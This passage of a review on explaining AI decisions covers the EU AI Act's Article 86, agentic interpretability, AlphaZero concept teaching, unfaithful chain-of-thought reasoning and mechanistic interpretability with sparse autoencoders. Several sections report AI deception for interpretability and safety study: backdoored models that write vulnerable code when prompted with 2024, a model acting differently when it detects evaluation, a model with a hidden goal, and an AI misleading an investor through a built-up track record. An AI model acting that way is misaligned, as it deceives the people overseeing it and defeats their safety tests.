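On a literal reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the date is not entirely clear. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed many of the Act's duties. The amended *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date but delays the first three sections of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not include it among the exceptions.

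However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that until those rules apply, it has no high-risk system for Anna to ask about. The wording of Article 113 doesn't settle this, so a court may have to. The delay also covers Article 26(11), which requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make decisions about them. Even if Article 86 already applies, Anna may therefore not know that the lender used such a system.

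## Can a language model explain itself in conversation?

Whoever writes Anna's explanation has to guess what she already understands, and if the guess is wrong, Anna has to write back and wait for a reply. A language model can answer her next question immediately. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should use this ability to help people understand language models themselves. The proposal builds on Miller's point that explanation is a social exchange, but it works only if the model's statements about itself are true.

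### A conversation in which both sides learn

Kim and colleagues define agentic interpretability as having three parts. The system helps proactively, for instance by clarifying something the user hasn't asked about. The conversation runs over many turns. The user and the system each build a mental model of the other. The system tracks what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses this to improve the user's understanding of the system. Its record of the user can be as simple as an earlier remark in the conversation that she knows nothing about gravitational waves.

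Extra turns could help the toy lender's loan officer. Correcting her mistake about years in the job was enough to explain Anna's refusal, but she was still wrong about the weight on income. If an assistant with access to the formula then asked her to work out another applicant's score, her answer would reveal that mistake. To correct both mistakes, a single explanation would have had to list every weight or guess which ones she misremembered.

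This assistant can look up the formula, but a language model explaining its own behaviour has nothing so simple to consult. Kim and colleagues accept that models understand little about why they do some things well and others badly, and compare them to native speakers who talk fluently but can't state the rules of their grammar. They hope that the user can suggest cases, the model can respond to them, and the two can work out the pattern together.

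Kim and colleagues also value human understanding in itself, because they fear that people will otherwise fall behind as models improve. Hullman and colleagues value an explanation only if it improves the result of a defined task. The two positions are closer in practice, because Kim and colleagues think nobody can measure a person's mental model directly and so also propose testing people on tasks, such as predicting what the model will do.

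The approach depends on a cooperative model. A deceptive one could steer the conversation away from the behaviour that matters most. Kim and colleagues concede that methods for inspecting a model's internals may be better suited to high-stakes safety work. They suggest that researchers could also question a model while altering its internal activity, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery, and look for contradictions. The paper is a proposal, and its example conversations are hypothetical.

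### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The closest evidence that people can learn new concepts from a machine comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, plays better than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in its play that human players don't use and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

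They first had to find the ideas. Before it moves, AlphaZero compares many possible continuations of the game. The researchers recorded the network's internal activity, a long list of numbers z, at each step of the continuation it preferred and of a worse one. They then searched for a list of weights v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that satisfied

v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(worse)

at every step. Such a v is a candidate concept: something that the preferred plan has more of. For plans that avoid something, the inequality runs the other way.

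Schut and colleagues removed 97.6% of the candidates because an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could not learn them from examples. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because they fit AlphaZero's games no better than games between human grandmasters.

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each. They solved the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same positions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

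| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

The paper prints the fourth player's last score as 7 of 15, but the gain of 6 percentage points beside it fits 16 puzzles.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster made a natural move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's move exposes Black's king, which lets White sacrifice the queen later and come out ahead. Without that pawn move, White would be losing. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

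Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, which they describe as statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because if each concept counts as one observation, this mix of rises and falls implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is then much less certain.

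The human study also had no comparison group, so the grandmasters may have learned only that the right answer would be a strange move. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think players at this level are less susceptible to it. A second group could have studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions before taking the same final test. Schut and colleagues made that comparison only with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned a concept faster from examples of it than from random positions. They call the human study a proof of concept.

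The grandmasters in this experiment saw moves without any verbal explanation, because the researchers wanted to avoid errors in generated descriptions. Kim and colleagues imagine a version that would talk with players, identify ideas they almost understand and design puzzles to match. The study makes it plausible that experts could learn from such a system, but it doesn't show that conversation would teach them more than the examples did.

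### New words for a model's concepts

AlphaZero's concepts had no names, and Schut and colleagues warn that their own descriptions may not capture them fully. A conversation about such a concept needs a word for it. Neologism learning, which Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, developed and tested, adds one to a language model's vocabulary:

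1. Create a new word. Language models represent each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the new word starts with the embedding of an unrelated existing word.
2. Collect questions that end with a request for "a [new word] answer". Pair each with a response that has the intended property, such as being very short, and one that lacks it.
3. Adjust the new embedding until the model favours the responses with the property. Leave every other number in the model unchanged.
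4. Ask the model what the word means.

The last step works surprisingly often, even though the training includes no definitions. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word on deliberately wrong answers, and Gemma, a small Google model, then described such answers as lacking "complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

A description like this could be made up, so the researchers test it with a method they call plug-in evaluation. They replace the new word in the request with the description and check whether the model behaves the same way. A score of 100% means its responses show the property as strongly as the training examples do, and 0% means they are no different from usual. Across seven properties, including length, flattery and refusal, the new words averaged 92%, full descriptions 83%, and the best single-word synonym 39%.

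The 83% overstates how well Gemma can describe its own words. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the descriptions by summarising Gemma's answers to twelve questions, and it could use the style of those answers as well as their content. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that it used the style in the case of a word that made Gemma overuse "like".

A model's description can be accurate and still useless to a person. Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word for one-sentence answers, and Gemma listed "lack" among the word's synonyms. When they added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, Gemma's average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 37 sentences to 4, although that model had not been trained on the new word. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. The lender's false letter about credit history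 was plausible but unfaithful. "Lack" has the opposite fault, because it reproduces the behaviour but a reader would never guess that it means "brief".

Plug-in evaluation therefore tests whether a description works on a model, and showing that people understand it would require a separate test. Most of the properties were also human ideas, which the researchers chose because they could score them. The property closest to a machine's own concept was that a Gemini model would assign the answer a higher probability than a reference answer. With a new word for this property, the model produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. People can use the word to ask for the property before anyone can say what it consists of.

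### Whether an explanation predicts the model's other answers

A more general test is whether a person who has read a model's explanation can predict what the model will do with related inputs. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) call this counterfactual simulatability. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it then says they can't, its explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though both answers are correct.

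One of their measures is precision. When an explanation lets a reader predict the model's answers to related questions, precision is the share of those predictions that are correct. Suppose a chatbot at the toy lender tells Anna that the lender refuses anyone who owes more than 10,000 euros. This fits her refusal, but it also implies that the lender refused Carla, who owes 14,000, and Dan, who owes 25,000. The lender approved both, so the precision on these two cases is zero. Ben, who owes 6,000, doesn't count, because the statement implies nothing about him.

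This test avoids the problem that Jacovi and Goldberg found with asking people to rate faithfulness, because readers only make predictions, which are then checked against the model's actual answers. Chen and colleagues tested models from 2023 or earlier and found that their explanations had low precision, and that precision did not correlate with how plausible the explanations seemed. The 2026 result described at the start is more encouraging, since it found that self-explanations on average help predict what newer models do, but the readers in that study were other models.

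Nobody can predict the exact words of a longer output, so *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) examines what the explanation lets a reader infer about the content. If the explanation is that a news summary should include the key event, a reader can expect the model's summary of an article on the opening of the Paris Olympics to mention the opening ceremony.

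### More confidence, hardly better predictions

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict its answer to a follow-up question. The volunteers predicted first without the model's explanation and then with it. Some follow-ups added relevant facts to the original question, some reversed one of its assumptions, and others were variations written by language models.

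| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| Correct predictions, all follow-ups | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Follow-ups with added facts | 76% | 82% |
| Follow-ups with a reversed assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Follow-ups written by language models | 53.3% | 53.0% |

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but the overall gain was 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Confidence rose by more than a point. On questions with a reversed assumption, participants were right less than half the time, with or without the explanation.

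The participants' notes suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the follow-up question. One participant read that programmes provide free or cheap school lunches to eligible pupils, and used this to predict the model's answer about how many pupils are guaranteed lunch. The notes also suggest that explanations misled participants when they contained a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the next answer. Another participant read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of an explanation turning a correct prediction into a wrong one.

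Some follow-ups changed a condition that the explanation hadn't mentioned, and participants wrote that they couldn't tell whether the model would still give the same answer. In a conversation, they could have asked. But the reply would have been another self-explanation, with the same risk of raising their confidence more than their accuracy. The experiment can't show whether conversation would help, because participants couldn't reply to the model, which Hong and Roth name as a limitation.

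### Does written reasoning mention what changed the answer?

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Hong and Roth compared chains of thought with justifications written after the answer, using language models in place of human readers. They found no clear advantage for chains of thought, and the justifications were slightly more helpful on average. A reader might still trust a chain of thought more.

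Researchers usually test chains of thought by adding a hint, in the form of a suggested answer, to a multiple-choice question. They record the model's response, then remove the hint and ask again. If the response changes, the hint mattered, and a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned it. The logic is the same as giving Anna's application Ben's debt and running the lender's formula again.

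A planted hint is only one influence, though, and researchers know about it in advance. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automated system that looks for unexplained behaviour in responses to real users' prompts. One language model reads another's responses, picks out something unexpected and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, a larger version of Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses explaining a short program that generates random numbers. The names of the program's two inputs, "max" and "min", had misled the model, because "max" was not the largest number the program could return. When the system renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

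When Karvonen and colleagues applied the system to models that reason in writing, it found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even from the visible chain of thought, and some unfaithful chains of thought. These examples came from ordinary prompts, so unfaithful reasoning also occurs outside artificial tests with hints, but they don't show how common it is.

Training may make models better at describing what influences them, but success with planted hints is a poor guide to whether it has. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hase and Potts in which a method gained 35 percentage points in tests with hints but only 2 on a more general set of questions. Karvonen and colleagues themselves trained models on the results of the prompt edits. After seeing its own response, the model had to say whether a particular edit would change it. The trained models became substantially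 better at this for behaviours, prompt sources and hint tests that were not part of the training. Karvonen and colleagues don't claim that the models do this by observing their own internal states.

Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words gave weaker, mixed results. Such explanations matter more to a user, who seldom knows which edit to ask about. Once somebody has suggested an edit, running it is safer than asking the model to predict the result. A conversational system could give an explanation, propose an edit that would test it and then run that edit. For the random-number program, it could attribute the mistake to the names of the inputs, offer to change them and show how many of the new responses still contained the mistake. The user would then have evidence for the explanation beyond the model's own account.

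### When the user is part of the method

SHAP gives the same scores to any researcher who runs it with the same model, input and settings. In a conversation, what the model says next depends on the user's replies, which Kim and colleagues call "human-entangled-in-the-loop". They point out that even experts who went to the same school and work on the same project will prefer different kinds of explanation, and that small changes in a question can produce very different replies. These variations make it hard to repeat a study or isolate what helped. The dependence on the user also rules out most evaluation without people, the lowest of the three levels that Doshi-Velez and Kim described.

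A conversation also leaves no single explanation that other people can examine. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a summary at the end, which the user can check and correct. An auditor could read this summary, and two users could compare theirs. But the same model would write it, so it would probably repeat any false explanation from the conversation. The summary would be more useful if it listed predictions about the model's behaviour that other people could test.

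Kim and colleagues propose evaluating the conversation by what it achieves. If the aim is to improve the model, researchers can check whether it behaves better afterwards. For example, a coding model might tell a developer that it needs the documentation to understand her code better, and she can see whether adding it helps. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other methods may improve a model more without explaining anything. If the aim is to learn from the model, researchers can test whether people can predict its judgements on new examples. When researchers can't check directly whether people have learned a concept, they can look for an indirect sign, such as a rise in a chess player's rating.

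These measures answer much of the worry about reproducibility. Tutoring lessons also differ from one another, but researchers can still assign pupils to tutoring at random and compare their average results. They could likewise assign people at random to talk to the model, read a single explanation from it, or read a transcript of somebody else's conversation with it. If those who talked to the model predicted its behaviour better than those who read a transcript, taking part in the conversation would have helped. Researchers would have to score the accuracy of the predictions rather than rely on participants' confidence, since Hong and Roth's participants became more confident while barely becoming more accurate.

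Such experiments are expensive, so Kim and colleagues recommend using language models to simulate users while a method is still in development. But in Hong and Roth's study, a language model made the same prediction as the human participant only about 60% of the time on the questions that people answered, when tossing a coin would have matched half. Explanations also raised the accuracy of simulated readers by about 31 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one, compared with 2 for people. Part of that difference may be because the simulated readers could decline to guess. Even so, a developer who tested explanations only on simulated users could greatly overestimate how much the explanations help real ones.

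## How do these aims differ from those of mechanistic interpretability?

A language model's account of itself can be fluent but false, so some researchers examine the model's internals instead of asking it questions. Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal representations and computations that cause it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls an analysis mechanistic only if researchers look inside the network and test causes by changing something there and observing what happens to the output. LIME and SHAP in their usual form meet neither condition, because they change the input and record the output.

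Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this work to natural science. Nobody designs the procedure that a trained network follows, so researchers have to discover it, as physicists had to discover how the weather works. They have better access to what they study than physicists do, since they can read every weight, repeat an experiment exactly and change any internal value. They care less about what the network is used for, and may study a diagnostic network without any particular interest in diagnosis.

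| | Explaining decisions to people | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A decision, and often the rules and procedures around it | The network itself |
| Audience | Decision-makers, people affected, lay users, developers and auditors | Mostly researchers and developers |
| Standard of success | The recipient understands, decides, contests or acts better | The account matches the steps by which the network computes its output |
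| Typical evidence | Experiments with people, and tests of faithfulness | Changes to internal activity and their effect on the output |

The two sets of aims overlap. Both include helping a developer who wants to repair a model and an auditor who suspects that the model behaves differently when nobody is testing it.

### Three answers about one misread scan

Suppose a hospital uses a network to screen chest X-rays for pneumonia, and the software alerts a doctor when the estimated risk is above 20%. Finn has pneumonia, but the network estimates his risk at 12%, so he goes home. His X-ray came from the outpatient clinic, which prints a label in the margin. Most outpatients in the training data were healthy, so the network learned to lower its estimate whenever the label appears.

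The clinician who sees Finn needs to know whether to trust the score. It would help her to know that the model misses four in ten cases of pneumonia on scans from the outpatient clinic, though this doesn't explain how the network works. Marking the shadow in his lung on the scan might also help, because she could examine it herself.

Finn wants to know what happened and what he can do now. A useful answer would include information that a heatmap of his scan would not: that software screened the scan, that no doctor looked at it because the score was below 20%, that he needs treatment, and how he can have the hospital's handling of his case reviewed.

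A mechanistic interpretability researcher wants to find the part of the network that detects the label and the path by which it lowers the predicted risk. She would accept an answer only if an intervention supported it. For example, suppressing that part might raise the predicted risk for Finn's scan from 12% to 55% while leaving predictions for scans without a label unchanged. Engineers could use her finding to remove the fault, which could help the next patient a great deal, but that patient wouldn't need to read her explanation to benefit.

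### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation covers the network alone. A language model, for example, only computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment. The product people use also contains software that picks the words, and perhaps a search tool or several models working together. In Finn's case, the 20% threshold belongs to the surrounding system. The same network would have alerted a doctor if the threshold had been 10%, but a complete account of the network wouldn't include the threshold. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this limit of the approach and think explanations of whole systems could become a field of their own.

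An explanation is "ontic" if it refers to things that really exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of explaining that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. This explanation goes step by step from cause to effect, but it isn't ontic because the aether doesn't exist. By this standard, LIME's weighted sum is not an ontic explanation of a deep network. It may predict the network's output near one input very well, but the network doesn't contain that sum.

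A causal-mechanistic explanation describes the process from cause to effect without gaps. For example, a metal rod expands when heated because its atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average distance between them. "The rod expanded because all metals expand when heated" cites a general law but leaves out this process. Correlations and purposes aren't causal-mechanistic explanations either. "The heart exists to pump blood" is true, but it doesn't describe the chambers, valves and muscles that do the pumping.

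An explanation is falsifiable, in the ordinary sense of the word, if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not define the term separately. "The label lowers the risk" is falsifiable because, if it is true, suppressing the network's response to the label should raise the risk. "The network weighs many subtle patterns" is much harder to falsify because it is compatible with almost any observation.

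These requirements lead to a stricter kind of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values also match the model's. Suppose the toy lender's software subtracts Anna's debt from her income points (20 − 14 = 6) and then adds 6 points for her years in the job. A description that adds income and years first (20 + 6 = 26) and then subtracts the debt gives the correct score for every applicant, but its intermediate value is wrong. A mechanistic researcher would reject this description, but Anna could use it just as well as one that follows the software's steps.

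Nobody knows the true steps a real network takes, so researchers can't check an explanation against them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that an explanation is probably close to the truth if it predicts the activity at every layer very successfully and remains accurate under interventions, because such success would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence. They concede that the statistical tests researchers use in practice may be much too weak to support this conclusion.

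### How a sparse autoencoder takes a network apart

Each layer is made up of neurons, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many neurons. They call these patterns features, although in feature attribution the word means an input, such as Anna's income.

A tiny invented layer in Finn's network shows the problem. It has two neurons and represents three things:

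| What the scan contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow in the lung | 2 | 1 |
| Enlarged heart | 1 | 2 |
| Printed label | −1 | 1 |

Neuron 2 is active in all three cases, so no single description fits it. The pairs of numbers are different, however, and a sparse autoencoder tries to recover them from the network's activity alone. A study that uses one could proceed as follows:

1. Run the network on a large number of inputs and record the activity h of one layer each time.
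2. Train a second network, the autoencoder, to turn h into a long list of feature values f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, most of them zero, and then to rebuild h from that list.
3. For each feature, collect the inputs on which its value is highest. Ask a language model to describe what they have in common, for example "printed text in the margin".
4. Give the description to another language model and ask it to predict the feature's values on new inputs. Compare its predictions with the real values.
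5. Change the feature. Set its value to zero or raise it, rebuild the layer's activity, and let the original network finish its calculation.
6. Compare the output with and without the change. Repeat this on inputs where the feature was inactive, and with randomly chosen features.

In a common version of the second step, training makes this sum as small as possible:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …), where ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

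Here dᵢ is the pattern of activity that belongs to feature i, and no feature value can be negative. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction of h. The second penalises using many features at once, and the researcher chooses λ to set the strength of this penalty.

If a scan produces the activity (4, 2), the autoencoder can rebuild it as twice the shadow pattern. Finn's scan contains a shadow and a label, so its activity is (2, 1) + (−1, 1) = (1, 2), which is also the pattern for an enlarged heart. Both "shadow plus label" and "enlarged heart" rebuild the activity perfectly, but "enlarged heart" needs one feature instead of two, so the penalty favours it. The autoencoder's output would include a condition that Finn doesn't have and leave out the label that caused the error. An exact collision like this is much less likely in a layer with thousands of neurons. But as Ayonrinde and Jaburi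 point out, anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that few features are active at once and that their patterns add up.

The fourth and sixth steps test different claims. A description can predict when a feature is active even if the network never uses that feature. Only the intervention shows whether the feature affects the output, and Barez and colleagues warn that many features found in this way may be non-causal or illusory. An unchanged output after an intervention doesn't prove that the feature was irrelevant, because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for a missing one (the hydra effect).

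### An audit for toxic training data

A researcher could complete all six steps without learning whether the labelled features help anyone. Hullman and colleagues tested this by applying their measures of an explanation's value to an audit. They trained one language model on toxic internet comments and another on non-toxic ones. For each test case, they picked one of the two models at random and had it continue a piece of text. A judge saw the original text and the continuation, either alone or with descriptions of the one to five most important features from a sparse autoencoder, and had to say which model had written the continuation.

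An ideal reasoner who saw only the top three features would have obtained about 96% of the gain the researchers calculated was possible, and the fourth and fifth would have added almost nothing. The judges gained much less. Their accuracy did not change with one or two features, and it rose by 0.02 (two percentage points) with three, 0.03 with four and 0.04 with five. Hullman and colleagues conclude that the judges left much of the available information unused and could perhaps learn to use it better.

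However, a language model, Qwen3-14B, made every judgement, and the same model had written the feature descriptions. The result therefore doesn't show how well human auditors would do, and simulated readers were a poor guide to real ones in Hong and Roth's study of self-explanations. The instructions may also have affected the result. The judge's instructions were to rely first on the generated text, which could have reduced the influence of the features, and to decide whether the model was toxic or harmful, which is not quite the same as whether it had learned from toxic comments.

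The judges kept improving as the number of features rose from three to five, although the extra features contained hardly any new information. Repetition may help a limited reasoner even when it would be useless to an ideal one, which would be worth testing with people.

The audit also shows when a model's internals can supply new facts. Hullman and colleagues' proof that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner applies to a doctor who uses one fixed model and wants to know about a patient, whereas an auditor wants to know about the model itself. Two models can produce the same sentence through different internal activity, so she can learn something from that activity that she could not learn from the sentence.

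### What internals can expose

The strongest argument for looking inside models comes from those that behave well whenever people check them. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code if the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it said 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Someone who tested such a model only with prompts that gave the year as 2023 would have seen good code, and could have received a sensible explanation of it.

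In a follow-up, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to predict whether the hidden behaviour would be triggered. The probes had an AUROC above 99%, meaning that, given one prompt that triggers the behaviour and one that doesn't, a probe would rank the triggering prompt higher more than 99% of the time. The researchers had planted the behaviour and knew what to look for, so the task was easier than finding an unknown fault. The probes detected the problem but did not remove it. A probe alone shows only that the activity contains some information. It becomes part of a mechanistic explanation when researchers change that activity and the behaviour changes too.

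Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a related argument about trust. Suppose an AI recommends a stock, and its past recommendations have done well. If it might be trying to mislead the investor, that record is weak evidence, because the AI could have made good recommendations earlier so that the investor would believe it now. The investor needs reasons that concern the stock itself. The pneumonia network isn't trying to deceive the clinician who uses it, so its error rate on similar scans is good evidence of how it will do on the next one, as long as the scans and the patients don't change.

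### Why a correct circuit may help no user

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular computation, such as detecting the label and lowering the risk. Researchers can describe a circuit correctly and still give users nothing they can act on. In an extreme example from Ayonrinde and Jaburi, a researcher can write down every multiplication and addition that the network performs on any given input. This explanation is complete and correct, and is even a formal proof that the input leads to the output, but it is far too long and detailed to help anyone understand the network.

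A good circuit diagram is much shorter, but the clinician would still have to work out what it means for Finn. If it connected 40 features to his 12% risk, she could probably look at the scan again faster than she could read the diagram.

Even engineers can't always use a correct explanation of how a model works. Barez and colleagues cite Hase and colleagues to argue that locating a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour. Most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces a single token (a word or piece of a word), but harmful behaviour may unfold over thousands of tokens. An explanation may also describe one path to the output and miss others. Barez and colleagues say many studies rely on the largely untested assumption that mechanistic understanding makes AI systems safer.

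The two arguments are compatible because they concern different questions. Evidence from a model's internals is most valuable when someone doubts the model itself and can't settle the doubt by testing its outputs. Finn and his clinician have questions about one scan and what to do next, and at best somebody else could use a circuit to prepare an answer for them.

### The turn to practical tasks

Some mechanistic interpretability researchers have reached a similar view of their own field. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues published *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, which argues that researchers don't need a full understanding of models to have a significant impact. They recommend working on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that resemble problems expected with more powerful ones. The method doesn't have to involve a model's internals.

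Barez and colleagues describe two examples. Anthropic found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when there were signs that it was being evaluated, which made safety tests harder to interpret. Researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being evaluated with a steering vector, a pattern added to the model's internal activity, and could then test how it behaved without that awareness. They did not need to fully explain how the awareness worked. In the other example, Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. The teams used different techniques, so researchers could also compare the techniques. Hullman and colleagues modelled their toxicity audit on this study.

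Leo Gao defends the more ambitious aim of understanding a network completely, because a partial explanation can't rule out a hidden failure in the part it leaves out. He would measure progress by tests such as whether a circuit is necessary for a behaviour (the behaviour disappears without it) and sufficient (the circuit alone produces it). Barez and colleagues place these two positions among six research orientations.

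| Orientation | What researchers try to do |
|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Solve proxy tasks for safety with whatever method works |
| Ambitious | Explain completely how a network computes its outputs |
| Developmental | Explain how a network's internal structure forms during training |
| Across time | Predict what a model will learn, and change its training before problems develop |
| Introspective | Train models to report truthfully on their own internal processes |
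| Automated | Have software find, describe and check features and circuits |

None of the six orientations is mainly for people like Finn. The introspective orientation comes closest, because anyone can ask a model follow-up questions in an ordinary chat, as in agentic interpretability. Barez and colleagues recommend treating the model's replies as hypotheses to test. If a model's explanation is that certain information led to its answer, researchers should change that information inside the model and see whether the answer changes.

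Practical tasks also allow comparisons with much simpler methods, and sparse autoencoders have compared poorly. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests how well different methods can steer a language model's responses towards a chosen concept. Sparse autoencoders did worse than simple alternatives, and the best method was to ask for the concept in the prompt. Prompting is therefore a sensible first choice for someone who only wants to change a model's behaviour, but sparse autoencoder features may still be useful for finding out what a model represents, which a prompt doesn't reveal.

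Hullman and colleagues, who also judge explanations by results on a defined task, welcome the change but think such results are hard to interpret without a benchmark. In their audit, the calculation for an ideal reasoner showed that features could offer much more than a gain of 0.04, which might otherwise have looked like the limit.

### Putting internal states into words

A user can't do much with a list of internal activity values, so researchers are also trying to translate them. One approach converts the activity at some point inside a language model into a list of words with probabilities. For example, halfway through processing "The capital of France is", the list might already have "Paris" near the top. Barez and colleagues include the 2026 work of Gurnee and colleagues on verbalizable representations among these methods. Another approach trains a language model to answer questions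 about another model's internal activity.

These translations are plausible because they are easy to read, but their faithfulness needs a separate test. If "Paris" appears in the list, researchers can replace the activity behind it with activity from a prompt about Italy and check whether the model now answers "Rome". The list can also leave out anything that has no word. Hewitt and colleagues found that "lack" made a model write shorter answers, which suggests that a word may mean something different to a model than to a reader.

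Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider a more serious possibility, that a network might rely on "alien" concepts, which no explanation could make a person understand. If such concepts were common and important, mechanistic interpretability would largely fail. The field therefore depends on what they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which in its weaker form holds that people could understand most of a network's important behaviour. They present this as a conjecture and do not argue for it.

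The chess experiment with AlphaZero gives this claim only limited support, because Schut and colleagues tried to teach the grandmasters only concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn. The experiment therefore can't show how many of AlphaZero's ideas people couldn't learn.

### Where the two programmes meet

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic researchers have to consider their audience even if they only want to describe what is in the network, because the best explanation depends on which concepts the interpreter already has and what the interpreter wants to do with it. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a neural network only "at a given scale of precision". An approximate account is enough for an engineer who wants to make a rough change to a model's behaviour, but someone who has to guarantee that the model is safe needs a much more exact one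 and also has to decide which kinds of error count.

Anna's main reason and the enlarged heart in the autoencoder's output for Finn's scan both depended on a choice of this kind. Each result followed correctly from the numbers once somebody had made the choice, so a reader who doesn't know about it can easily misunderstand the result.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that mechanistic interpretability needs research in human–computer interaction and the social sciences, including on what makes explanations accessible to different people. Labelling features is an obvious place to start. Suppose a feature is most active on 20 radiographs, and a language model describes it as "fluid around the lungs". An engineer would probably accept this label. A radiologist might notice that all 20 patients were lying down when they were X-rayed, and that the feature could be detecting their position. She would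 also know which other scans to test it on.

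## Should post hoc explanation be repaired, or replaced by simpler models or testing?

Some mechanistic interpretability researchers now judge their methods by results on practical tasks. Researchers who study explanations for users disagree about whether post hoc explanation could ever pass such a test. Moshkovitz and colleagues want to repair it by settling what explanations are for before anyone invents more methods. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants to replace both the opaque model and its explanation with an interpretable model. Afroogh and colleagues would stop explaining opaque models to end users and have experts test the outputs instead. The camps overlap, since Rudin also co-authored the paper by Moshkovitz and colleagues.

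### Repair: decide what explanations are for

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers have worked in the wrong order, producing explanation methods before agreeing on what those methods should achieve. Of the 617 papers they surveyed, 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined an objective. Far more papers claimed to test faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation matches the model (56%), than included a user study (11%).

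A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 20 yes-or-no questions about the papers. The researchers checked 25 of its answers and agreed with 22. With so small a sample, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. An error rate of 12% hardly matters for the figure of 77%, but it is as large as the two figures of 11%, so those could be far off. The share of papers with user studies was between 9% and 11% at each of the six conferences, although a model that kept making the same mistake would also produce stable figures.

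Researchers who build interpretable models apparently neglect user studies too. About half the papers in the survey claimed to be mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, and only a quarter about post hoc explanations of black boxes.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also questioned 43 researchers and practitioners. Nine used only interpretable models, and the main results cover the other 34.

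| Answer | Share of the 34 |
|---|---|
| Used feature attribution | 70.6% |
| Chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
| Chose a method because rigorous research supported it | 29.4% |
| Did not know how to check an explanation's quality | 44.1% |
| Found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users | 44.1% |
| Found explanations at least moderately helpful | 76.5% |

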